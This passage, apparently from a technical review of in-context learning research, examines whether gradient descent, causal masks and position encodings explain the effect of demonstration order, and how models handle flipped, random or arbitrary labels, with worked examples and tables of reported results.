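However, the mask allows this procedure but doesn't require it. The proof covers one setting of the weights, repeated in every layer. Ding and colleagues also trained ordinary 24-layer transformers with a causal mask on linear regression. The squared error was 0.19 when all layers shared the same weights and 0.016 when each layer had its own. The lower error agrees with Akyürek and colleagues' finding that deep causal networks can come close to least squares. Unmasked networks still did better in both cases, which is why some researchers propose letting the demonstrations attend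 to one another.

The starting weights make little difference to this debate. Some earlier constructions required them to be zero, which is an odd assumption for a model that has already learned a task. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a multi-layer transformer can perform several steps of gradient descent from any starting weights, and Ding and colleagues had already given versions of their own results that allow this. Different starting weights could help explain why a model keeps predicting the original labels when its demonstrations flip them. But the steps in the 2025 proof average over all the demonstrations, so the result is the same in any order.

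Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, offer a looser version of the sequential reply. They start from Dai and colleagues' account and compare an ordinary prompt to training with a batch size of one. Because of the mask, earlier demonstrations affect each later one's update. To avoid this, they run the model separately on each demonstration with the query, average the results at a chosen layer and insert the average into a run on the query alone.

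With four demonstrations, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 53.0% to 65.2% on a task about whether one sentence implies another, and from 28.7% to 29.3% on AG News. Averaging would remove order effects whatever their cause, so the method's success does not confirm the gradient descent explanation. Some of the gains may also come from choosing the method's layer on 300 labelled examples that the ordinary prompt does not use.

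The batch-size analogy also conflicts with some evidence on the number of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues argue that more demonstrations should let the updates diverge more, and they cite a report by Lu and colleagues that performance varied more with more examples. The later studies of longer prompts found that it varied less with more examples in classification.

### Context as an implicit weight update

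A more recent version of the weight-update idea is exact and applies to nonlinear attention. In a transformer, a small feed-forward network follows each attention layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of the context on the output is the same as that of a change to the first weight matrix $W$ of this network. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone and $A(C,x)$ the output with context $C$. In the simplest case, the change is

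$$\Delta W=\frac{W\left(A(C,x)-A(x)\right)A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If all the quantities are single numbers, with $W = 2$, $A(x) = 1$ and $A(C,x) = 1.5$, then $\Delta W = 1$. The block's first step gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 with the context, and (2 + 1) × 1 = 3 without it. The two calculations have the same result, but the model never computes $\Delta W$.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from adding context tokens one at a time as steps of online gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form is purely algebraic, because any series of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen linear loss. The identity holds for any prompt, even one without a task, and for a network with random weights. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, it reduces to a single averaged gradient step on squared error. Dherin and colleagues also report that the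 implicit changes track those of fine-tuning in transformers trained on linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity and leaves its application to models trained on language for future work.

An exact identity must reproduce every order effect. If reordering the demonstrations changed $A(C,x)$ from 1.5 to 1.4, $\Delta W$ would change from 1 to 0.8, and the outputs would still agree. The identity passes the order test because $\Delta W$ is calculated from the attention output in each order, so it cannot predict the outcome. $\Delta W$ also depends on the query, whereas a learner fits its weights once to a set of examples and then applies them to every new case.

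### Does any version predict recency?

The claim that in-context learning is exactly equivalent to averaged gradient descent fails the order test, whether the gradient descent is supposed to happen in the whole model or in a hidden part of it. The implicit weight update account passes the test but makes no predictions. Sequential gradient descent, either one demonstration at a time or through Ding and colleagues' causal layers, is therefore the only version with a definite prediction that could be right.

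The gradient-descent account correctly predicts the direction of the order effect when the inputs resemble one another, as film reviews do. Its prediction of how the effect changes with the number of demonstrations depends on the network's depth. Suppose all inputs equal 1, half the labels are +1 and half are −1, and the step size is 1. In a two-layer causal network, the standard deviation of the network's prediction across random orders falls from 0.16 with four demonstrations to 0.04 with 64. This matches the decline researchers have measured in classification. But in the limit of many layers, the network's prediction equals the last label no matter how many demonstrations come before it, so the order effect never shrinks.

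The size of the effect depends on the step size, which an experimenter could estimate from a separate measurement. For the sentiment prompt, log loss is a more natural choice than squared error. With log loss, one-at-a-time gradient descent moves the margin for "positive" in proportion to the error in the predicted probability. If the model starts with no preference and all the reviews, including the query, are equally similar, the shift in the margin after a single demonstration determines every later step. The table gives the resulting margins in nats for the original order, in which the labels alternate and end with "positive", and for the reordered prompt, which ends with two negatives.

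| Shift from one demonstration | Original order | Reordered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.64 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | −1.05 | 1.65 |

To produce the order effect of 0.98 nats in the opening example, a single demonstration would therefore have to shift the margin by about 0.7 nats. A model that already labelled the reviews correctly would have smaller errors to correct, so its order effect should be smaller too.

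Shen and colleagues' measurements cannot test this prediction because they combine variation across the whole vocabulary and compare it with fine-tuning at preset learning rates. A direct test would measure the margin with no demonstrations and with one, then use those values to predict the margins for longer prompts in each order. If one demonstration moved the margin by 0.25 nats but reordering four demonstrations moved it by a full nat, this simple form of sequential gradient descent would correctly predict the direction of the change but not its size.

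## How much of the order effect comes from the architecture?

A causal mask can make a network sensitive to order through sequential gradient descent, but the mask also affects everything else the network computes, whatever algorithm it runs. Position encodings, which mark each token's position, do the same. Neither is part of the loss, so two networks can reach the same loss and still respond differently to a reordered prompt. For example, Chaudhry and Gadkari's small transformers were almost equally accurate with and without position information, but only the network without it was guaranteed to ignore order.

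### What the mask and the position encodings do

In the film-review prompt, the mask lets tokens in the last review attend to the other three reviews, but tokens in the first review can't attend to any of the others. This difference affects the answer only from the second attention layer on, where the query attends to vectors that already contain information from earlier reviews.

Suppose the query and each review take up one position each, and each layer replaces the vector at a position with a weighted average of the vectors that position can attend to. The table gives the share of the query's final vector that comes from each starting vector. "Equal" means all the vectors in the average get the same weight. "Halving" means the weight halves with each step back, as it might with a position encoding that favours nearby tokens.

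| Weights | Layers | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Equal, each position keeps half its vector | 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Halving | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Halving | 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Halving | 4 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

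With equal weights, the first review dominates after two layers because every later position already contains part of it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the causal mask as a directed graph in which information flows only forwards, so only the first token can reach every position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives the same bias towards early positions for deep networks with this mask.

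Position encodings can counteract the advantage of early tokens. Absolute encodings give each place in the prompt its own vector, while relative encodings, such as the rotary kind, make an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes encodings, which concern how a network represents order, from position bias, which concerns how its architecture processes order. In the table, halving weights favour the last review after one or two layers but the first review after four. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds this trade-off for relative encodings, which favour nearby tokens within each layer but only partly offset the advantage that early tokens accumulate across layers.

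Real transformers also add each layer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The third row imitates this by letting every position keep half of its own vector. The shares then form a U, but its right-hand end is the query, not the last review. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine the mask, the retained vectors and the position encodings in one calculation, which often gives a U-shaped profile. They suggest this partly explains why models underuse information in the middle of a long prompt. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their profiles were about 85% closer to the measured influence of the input tokens than those from two simpler calculations, one that left out the retained vectors and one that gave them a fixed share.

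This theory can predict either a primacy or a recency effect, depending on the depth of the network and how quickly the attention weights fall with distance. The switching source in the training-objective account could also produce either effect, but here researchers can measure the weights in a trained model before they reorder any prompt. Those weights also depend on training, so a profile that uses them does not isolate the effect of the architecture. The profile also measures how strongly a review affects the answer, but not whether the review raises the probability of its own label.

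### Prompts that share a first demonstration

Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) looked for position effects inside pretrained models in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*. They arranged five demonstrations in all 120 orders and recorded the vector from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, orders with the same first demonstration tended to give similar vectors. Orders with the same last demonstration also tended to give similar vectors, but the similarity was weaker. Small changes to tokens near either end of the prompt also affected this vector more than changes in the middle.

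They explain the role of the first demonstration with a theorem about a simplified attention network. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so later tokens don't affect its path through the layers. In the simplified network, all the other tokens converge on the same point as the first. Two prompts that open with the same token therefore end with the same vector if the network is deep enough.

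Many models put the same start token before every prompt. For these models, the theorem, taken literally, implies that all 120 orders should converge on one vector, leaving no clusters. The theorem helps explain why early tokens have a lasting influence, but not why orders with different first demonstrations stay apart.

Pham and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen2.5-72B. Over roughly the first half of the layers, 80–90% of the last token's attention went to the first token, which they take as support for the theorem. But a head's attention may go to the first token because it has to go somewhere and does no harm there, as Riechers and colleagues suggested for start tokens. If so, heavy attention to the first token is poor evidence that the first demonstration influences the answer.

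Their most direct test of the architecture used four 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. One had both a causal mask and position encodings, one had only the mask, one had only the encodings, and one had neither. They repeated the comparison with sinusoidal, rotary and trainable encodings. Early tokens had markedly more influence when, and only when, the network had a causal mask. Without a mask, the influence of late tokens depended on the encoding, staying high with sinusoidal encodings but not with rotary or trainable ones.

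This experiment changes one component at a time, but it has two weaknesses. First, all four networks were trained on next-token prediction, and without a mask, a network has access to the token it has to predict. The unmasked networks can therefore learn to copy instead of predict, unless training scores only the token after the end of a passage. Second, the test prompts were strings of 50 to 100 random words, so the results concern the influence of tokens, not the effect of reordering demonstrations on answers.

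Pham and colleagues used the clusters to find a good prompt faster. Six candidate demonstrations with room for four give 360 possible prompts, but the team tested only six, putting each candidate first once and filling the other places at random. They kept the prompt on which the model was most confident. For Qwen2.5-14B this gave an average accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 88.3% for a search of all 360 prompts and 85.0% for a random prompt. Six tries can therefore be enough to find a good prompt. Showing that the first demonstration matters would require a control that also tries six prompts, but chooses them without regard to which demonstration comes first.

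### Causal models compared with prefix models

A prefix model lets all the tokens in the prompt attend to one another and applies a causal mask only to the text it generates. In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared three prefix models with four causal ones. For each test question, they drew ten demonstrations, arranged them in 20 orders and took the model's most common answer. When that answer was right but the model was wrong in at least one order, the question is counted as unstable in the table, which covers five of the seven models. SST-5 is a film-review task with five grades of sentiment.

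| Model | Type | SST-5 accuracy (%) | SST-5 unstable (%) | MMLU unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | Prefix | 36.4 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | Prefix | 55.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | Causal | 49.0 | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | Causal | 48.3 | 58.4 | 19.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | Causal | 50.2 | 54.1 | 18.3 |

Flan-T5-XXL may be stable partly because it tends to give the same answer to different inputs, since its accuracy on SST-5 was low. That explanation doesn't work for Flan-UL2, which was the most accurate of the seven models and one of the most stable.

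Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mask, and found matching differences in the models' internal vectors. They moved one demonstration to different positions in the prompt and compared the resulting vectors for one of its tokens. The similarity was usually above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as about 0.55 in the 7B Llama model. In Llama, the vector from the first position, where the mask blocks attention to all other demonstrations, differed most from the rest.

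But the two groups differ in more than the mask. The prefix models come from the Flan family. Their original training included filling gaps in text, and their developers then trained them on large collections of tasks with instructions. The Llama models had different training data, a different objective and different position encodings. Any of these differences could affect order sensitivity.

The size of the effect also varies greatly between tasks when the mask stays the same. In later tests with the 7B Llama model, about 57% of the SST-5 questions were unstable, but only 8% of those on SST-2, a version with two labels. With five grades to choose from, the top answer may often lead by a small margin, which a modest shift can reverse. The mask could therefore cause a similar shift in both tasks but change many more answers on SST-5.

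For the 7B Llama model, the share of SST-5 questions counted as unstable rose from 55.6% with four demonstrations to 64.3% with 50, which complicates the earlier finding that order matters less with more demonstrations. The 13B model showed no steady trend. This measure counts a question as unstable if the model answers it wrongly in even one of 20 orders, so the share can rise even when overall accuracy varies less between orders.

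### Reducing the effect without changing the mask

Xiang and colleagues then reduced the effect by fine-tuning the causal models with a method called InfoAC. One part of the method trains the model to produce vectors for an early demonstration that resemble those a frozen copy of the model produces when the same demonstration comes last, where its vectors can include information from all the others. The other part trains the model to produce similar final vectors when the demonstrations in a prompt are reordered.

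On SST-5, the first part alone cut the unstable share for the 7B Llama model from 56.6% to 27.1%, and both parts together cut it to 15.9%. Accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.8%. The first part is better evidence that differences between the vectors matter, because the second directly rewards consistent answers and could reduce instability whatever its cause.

Xiang and colleagues describe the first part as giving early tokens access to later information, but it can't do this literally, because the causal mask remains in place and the later demonstrations can still be anything. The model could instead learn what the other demonstrations usually contribute and adjust the early vectors accordingly. The improvement did not depend on memorising the training examples, since it was about the same with demonstrations from a new pool.

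### A network that cannot respond to order

Invariant in-context learning takes the opposite approach and changes the architecture so that the order of the demonstrations cannot affect the answer. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, designed it to preserve two useful properties of causal models:

- **No information leakage.** The prediction for a demonstration cannot use that demonstration's own label. Training can then score the model on every label in the prompt and not only on the last.
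- **Context interdependence.** The representation of each demonstration can draw on other demonstrations.

A prefix model lets the encoding of each demonstration draw on the others, but it leaks labels. Encoding each demonstration separately prevents the leakage at the expense of this interdependence. Fang and colleagues prove that no single attention pattern among the demonstrations can prevent leakage, keep interdependence and be indifferent to order. Letting each demonstration attend to all the others but not itself doesn't help, because after two layers its label can reach it through the others.

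Their solution is to write the demonstrations twice. For the film-review prompt, it works as follows.

1. The prompt contains the four reviews with their labels, the same four again, and then the query.
2. In the first copy, each review attends only to itself.
3. In the second copy, each review attends to itself and to the first copies of the other three. Those first copies contain nothing from any other review, so its own label cannot leak back.
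4. The query attends to the second copies, each of which now includes information from all the others.
5. Position numbers restart at the beginning of each review, so they do not reveal which came first.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, with eight demonstrations per prompt. They used seven combinations of training and test tasks from a collection of 142 tasks. The invariant version averaged 42.4 across the seven, compared with 41.9 for the standard causal version. On test tasks from domains absent in training, the invariant version averaged 48.4 and the causal version 43.6. Two of the seven combinations accounted for almost three quarters of that 4.8-point gain. A prefix version, which is also invariant to order, had lower averages than the causal version in both comparisons, so invariance alone does not make a model accurate.

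Their most useful result about causes comes from a smaller experiment that changed the mask and the position encodings separately. The last column shows how often a random reordering changed the model's prediction.

| Version | Score | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard causal model | 43.4 | 25 |
| New position encodings only | 38.4 | 30 |
| New mask only | 44.8 | 10 |
| Both | 45.1 | 0 |

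The design guarantees the zero in the last row, since no weights could make that network respond to order. In the middle rows, changing the mask alone removed more than half of the effect, while changing the encodings alone slightly increased it. But once the new mask was in place, changing the encodings removed the remaining 10 points. The two components interact, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the order effect.

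All four versions started from a model already pretrained with a causal mask and ordinary position numbers, and the fine-tuning was short. The model with new position encodings may therefore have done worse partly because its weights had not adapted to them. The experiment shows that the mask contributes to order sensitivity in this model, but it does not support Fang and colleagues' broader claim that the causal design of language models is its root cause.

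### Training against the worst order

PEARL, from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, leaves the architecture alone and changes what training rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss over the orders that happen to occur in the data. PEARL lowers the loss for the order that the model handles worst. In simplified form, with $\sigma(p)$ for the demonstrations $p$ in order $\sigma$, it chooses the weights $\theta$ that solve

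$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)}\left[\max_{\sigma}\;\ell\big(\theta;\,\sigma(p),x,y\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the answer $y$ to the query $x$. Checking every order would take too long, so a second, smaller network learns to propose difficult ones. The two networks train in turn, one to raise the loss and the other to lower it, and the smaller network plays no part after training.

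The order effect that PEARL addresses is large for individual questions. Chen and colleagues tested every order of two to six demonstrations with Llama 3 8B. On one task, more than 50% of the questions had at least one order that scored no more than half the average across orders. On another task, more than 80% did. The worst score tended to fall as demonstrations were added, partly because the number of possible orders rises from two with two demonstrations to 720 with six.

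The next table shows average scores on four tasks that Chen and colleagues kept out of training, with four demonstrations per prompt. The worst score is based on the least successful of the 24 orders for each question.

| Fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B | Average order | Worst order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
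| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

PEARL raised the worst score by nine points, but 3.4 of those reflect better performance in general. The gap between the average and worst scores shrank by about a fifth, so most of the order sensitivity remained. InfoAC helped far less here than in Xiang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because these tasks differed from those it was trained on.

Shuffling the demonstrations in the fine-tuning data also had little effect, even though it makes their order uninformative. But the fine-tuning set had only 1,950 examples, far too few to show what a model would learn from shuffled text throughout pretraining, so this result doesn't rule out that models learn order sensitivity from ordered text.

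Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2-sized causal networks from scratch on linear functions, where the order of the demonstrations never carries information. With five demonstrations, ordinary training gave an average error of 1.28 and a worst-order error of 5.03. PEARL reduced these to 0.87 and 1.33. In the usual version of this task, always answering zero gives an error of about 1. The ordinary network did worse than that, so it was far from the lowest possible loss, and its order sensitivity may result from poor training. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a causal mask creates large order effects when the data give no reason for them.

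### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

Changing the mask in one model reduced its order sensitivity, so the architecture contributes. Changing the training of a model with the same mask also reduced it, so the weights, which depend on the objective and the data, contribute too. The second result does not show that the original data caused the sensitivity, because fine-tuning can train a model to compensate for a bias that the mask introduced. Similarly, a new mask can block a pattern that the model learned from ordered text.

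An experimenter could separate these causes by training networks from scratch and independently varying whether the demonstrations can all attend to one another and whether their order carries information in the training data. The networks would have the same number of parameters, position encodings, training examples and training budget. The experimenter would then apply the same reorderings to each network and measure how much the margin shifts, in nats.

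A comparison of networks with and without a causal mask should compute the training loss on the same tokens for both, such as the label of the query. A network without the mask can't be trained to predict every next token, because it would see the answers. If only the masked network were trained that way, the two would differ in objective as well as in mask. The network without the mask should also keep ordinary position encodings, because otherwise it would ignore order regardless of its training data.

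Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Pham and colleagues trained models from scratch with different masks and encodings, but measured the influence of tokens. Fang and colleagues measured changed predictions, but began with a pretrained causal model. Neither group varied whether order was informative. The best evidence on a causal mask with uninformative order comes from Akyürek and colleagues' regression experiments, in which a 16-layer causal network's predictions stayed close to those of a method that ignores order. If language models behaved the same way, a causal model trained on shuffled lists would show little order sensitivity on similar prompts. The mask would then allow order to affect the answer, but would not produce a large effect unless the model had learned to use order in training.

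## What happens when the labels are flipped, shuffled or renamed?

Changing the labels in a prompt changes the task that the demonstrations define, whereas reordering the prompt leaves each demonstration intact. Label experiments therefore test more directly whether a model learns from its demonstrations or relies on what it already knows. Their results often seem to conflict because researchers have changed the labels in different ways.

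The table lists four changes to the film-review prompt. The last column shows how a learner with no prior idea of what the labels mean would answer after seeing enough reviews to tell praise from criticism.

| Change | Labels in the demonstrations | Answer for a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | "positive" or "negative" by coin toss | Either, with even odds |
| Flipped labels | Praise is "negative", criticism is "positive" | "negative" |
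| Permuted labels | Praise is "neutral", mixed reviews are "negative", criticism is "positive" | "neutral" |
| Arbitrary labels | Praise is "bar", criticism is "foo" | "bar" |

This learner would learn flipped, permuted and arbitrary labels just as easily as the ordinary ones, since only the names differ. Only randomising the labels would remove the information it needs.

Reordering the answer options in a multiple-choice question is more like a test of order sensitivity than like the label experiments. If "Paris" moves from option A to option C, the correct letter changes, but the prompt still shows which letter stands for which answer. A model should therefore choose Paris both times without learning anything from demonstrations. If it switches to a different answer, the likely cause is a preference for a letter or a position, such as ChatGPT's preference for labels listed early.

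Scoring also varies between studies. A model that follows flipped demonstrations perfectly scores 0% in studies that count the usual label as correct, and 100% in studies that count the demonstrated label as correct.

### How many flipped examples should it take?

The training-objective account often relies on a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a high probability that "positive" means praise. Suppose the prior probability is 0.99 for the usual mapping and 0.01 for the flipped one, and that 10% of labels are wrong under either. A flipped demonstration then has a probability of 0.9 under the flipped mapping and 0.1 under the usual one, so each one multiplies the odds of the flipped mapping by 9. The table shows the probability of "positive" for a favourable query under this prior and under one that gives the flipped mapping a much lower probability.

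| Flipped demonstrations | Prior odds of 1 to 99 | Prior odds of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Three demonstrations reverse the answer under the first prior, and seven under the second. With random labels, each correct label divides the odds by 9, so equal numbers of correct and flipped labels cancel out and leave the odds at their prior value. The predictor therefore keeps answering correctly.

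These numbers depend on the choice of hypotheses as well as on the prior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) explains flipped and renamed labels with a different Bayesian model, based on Dirichlet distributions, which treats prior knowledge as imaginary earlier observations. If those observations consist of 99 usual labels and one flipped label, the predictor needs 98 flipped demonstrations, rather than three, to reach even odds.

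### Random labels and the dispute over accuracy

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

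Other changes hurt performance more. In most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tested, replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When the model had to produce the label itself, randomly pairing the inputs with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than randomly pairing them with labels from the original set. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

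Yoo and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averages across tasks hid large effects. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. On a hate-speech dataset, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost as much as 80 points. Wrong labels tended to have little effect on tasks where the model barely beat chance even with correct labels, because its accuracy had little room to fall.

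Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Many of Min and colleagues' results came from "channel" prediction, which chooses the label that makes the text of the query most probable. Yoo and colleagues found that this method is less sensitive to wrong labels than choosing the most probable label directly. Contextual calibration also reduced the sensitivity.

A model may lose confidence without changing its answer, so accuracy can miss an effect. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the correct label, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. For LLaMA-2 70B, random labels lowered it by 0.51 nats on SST-2, the two-label film-review task, and by 0.80 nats on AG News. The drops were usually smaller for smaller models, but were still 0.42 and 0.53 nats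 for the 7B version. They grew with the number of demonstrations, which helps explain why a test with 16 demonstrations found so little effect.

A Bayesian predictor can show this late decline if it also considers the possibility that the labels are coin tosses. Any pair of labels would then have a probability of 0.25, while one correct and one flipped label have a probability of 0.09 under the usual mapping. Each such pair multiplies the odds of coin tosses by about 2.8. If those odds start at one in a million, coin tosses become more likely than the usual mapping after 28 demonstrations, so 16 would have almost no effect.

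Gradient descent predicts a steadier decline. Suppose the model starts with a margin of 2.20 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 for the usual label. A correct label then produces an error of 0.1 and a flipped one an error of 0.9, so the two don't cancel. With log loss, a step size of 0.5 and one step per pair of correct and flipped labels, the margin falls to 0.29 nats after eight pairs. The probability of the usual label drops from 0.90 to 0.57, but it remains the model's answer throughout. This would reconcile Min and colleagues' accuracy figures with Kossen and colleagues' log-probabilities. Over the first dozen demonstrations, the Bayesian predictor's confidence hardly moves, while the gradient learner's falls from the start.

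*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared in-context learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 16 examples. The researchers used six classification datasets and varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all. The scores below are averages of F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Model and method | All labels correct | Half corrupted | All corrupted |
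|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, in context | 37.9 | 32.0 | 29.4 |
| GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-J, in context | 47.3 | 36.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 44.8 | 36.8 | 25.4 |

In GPT-J, the larger model, in-context learning and fine-tuning responded to corrupted labels in almost the same way, as we would expect if the two were similar. But this is weak evidence, because the models did poorly even with correct labels. On the two-label tasks, GPT-J scored only 54.0 in context and 47.2 after fine-tuning. The experiment also mixes two manipulations. Corrupting every label flips the labels in a two-label task, but when there are more labels, each example gets a random wrong one, so there is no consistent new mapping to learn.

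### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split in-context learning into two abilities. Task recognition uses the demonstrations to identify a task that the model already knows. Task learning acquires a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model that only recognises tasks uses the inputs and the labels but ignores which label goes with which input:

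$$p(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}).$$

Flipping the labels would not affect such a model if each label were equally common, because the inputs and the frequency of each label would stay the same.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to isolate recognition. To isolate learning, they removed all descriptions of the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They drew a new assignment of these labels to classes for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to be biased towards "negative". The tests covered 16 datasets and models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

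Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations were added, and the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary labels as with natural ones. The gains were larger on sentiment classification than on the harder task of judging whether one sentence implies another.

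However, success with arbitrary labels doesn't prove that a model has learned a new task. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn that praise is now called "1". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues ran a stricter test using private messages between two of the researchers, which no training corpus could have contained. Models had to say who wrote each message. All but one beat chance, so those models must have learned something about the two writers from the prompt.

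A single mechanism could produce both abilities. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives both, for linear functions, from one predictor with a prior over tasks. Suppose the weight in $y = wx$ was always close to 2 or −2 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The prompt contains examples with inputs of 1 and labels that average 3, with a noise variance of 1. The ideal estimate of the weight is 2.01 after one example, 2.09 after ten, 2.50 after 100 and 2.91 after 1,000. One example is enough to choose between the two familiar tasks, but learning the unfamiliar weight of 3 takes hundreds.

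The Bayesian account can therefore explain why recognition needs few demonstrations and learning needs many. It does not explain why learning improves with model size, since an ideal predictor has no size. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. An ideal predictor would have no such conflict, so the competition must come from how networks learn.

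### Do models follow flipped labels?

When labels are flipped, recognition favours the usual answer and learning favours the opposite one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class, and counted the usual label as correct.

When every label in the demonstrations was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 followed the flipped labels most of the time. The lowest score among Google's PaLM models was 31%. The accuracy of small models changed little, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

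The trend was similar with arbitrary labels. When Wei and colleagues replaced the natural labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence implies another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did clearly better than chance only at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues describe the abilities to learn flipped labels and arbitrary ones as both emerging with scale.

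Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They found that, given enough demonstrations, many models predicted the flipped labels significantly better than chance. But the models stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off instead of closing. On SST-2, the gap in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.52 nats for LLaMA-2 7B and 0.17 for the 70B version. On AG News, it was 0.75 nats for the 7B model and 1.00 for the 70B, so greater size didn't help there. Instructions explaining the flip helped at first, but made no difference once there were many demonstrations.

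Models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class. This matches the Bayesian prediction well, since neither assignment is more likely in advance. It also supports Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that the usual meaning of the labels interferes with learning when they are flipped.

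The lasting gap is harder to explain. In the two-mapping calculation, the predictor becomes as certain of a flipped mapping as of the usual one after about ten demonstrations. It would stay less certain of the flipped mapping if it treated flipped labels as temporary. Suppose a flipped mapping has a 10% chance of reverting to the usual one before each new example, while the usual mapping almost never flips. However many flipped examples it sees, the predictor gives the flipped label a probability of only 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a usual label after usual examples. The difference in entropy is 0.16 nats, close to the 0.17 measured for LLaMA-2 70B on SST-2. But a different chance of reverting would give a different gap, so the match is only weak evidence for this explanation.

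The same assumption also implies that recent examples should count for more. Kossen and colleagues tested this by switching between ordinary and flipped labels partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of each, the models' predictions favoured whichever mapping came last. A predictor that assumed a single fixed mapping would make the same predictions in either order. Sequential gradient descent also favours the last mapping, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

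### Can small models flip their labels?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. He reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, the most pessimistic recent result, and concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of labels at this scale.

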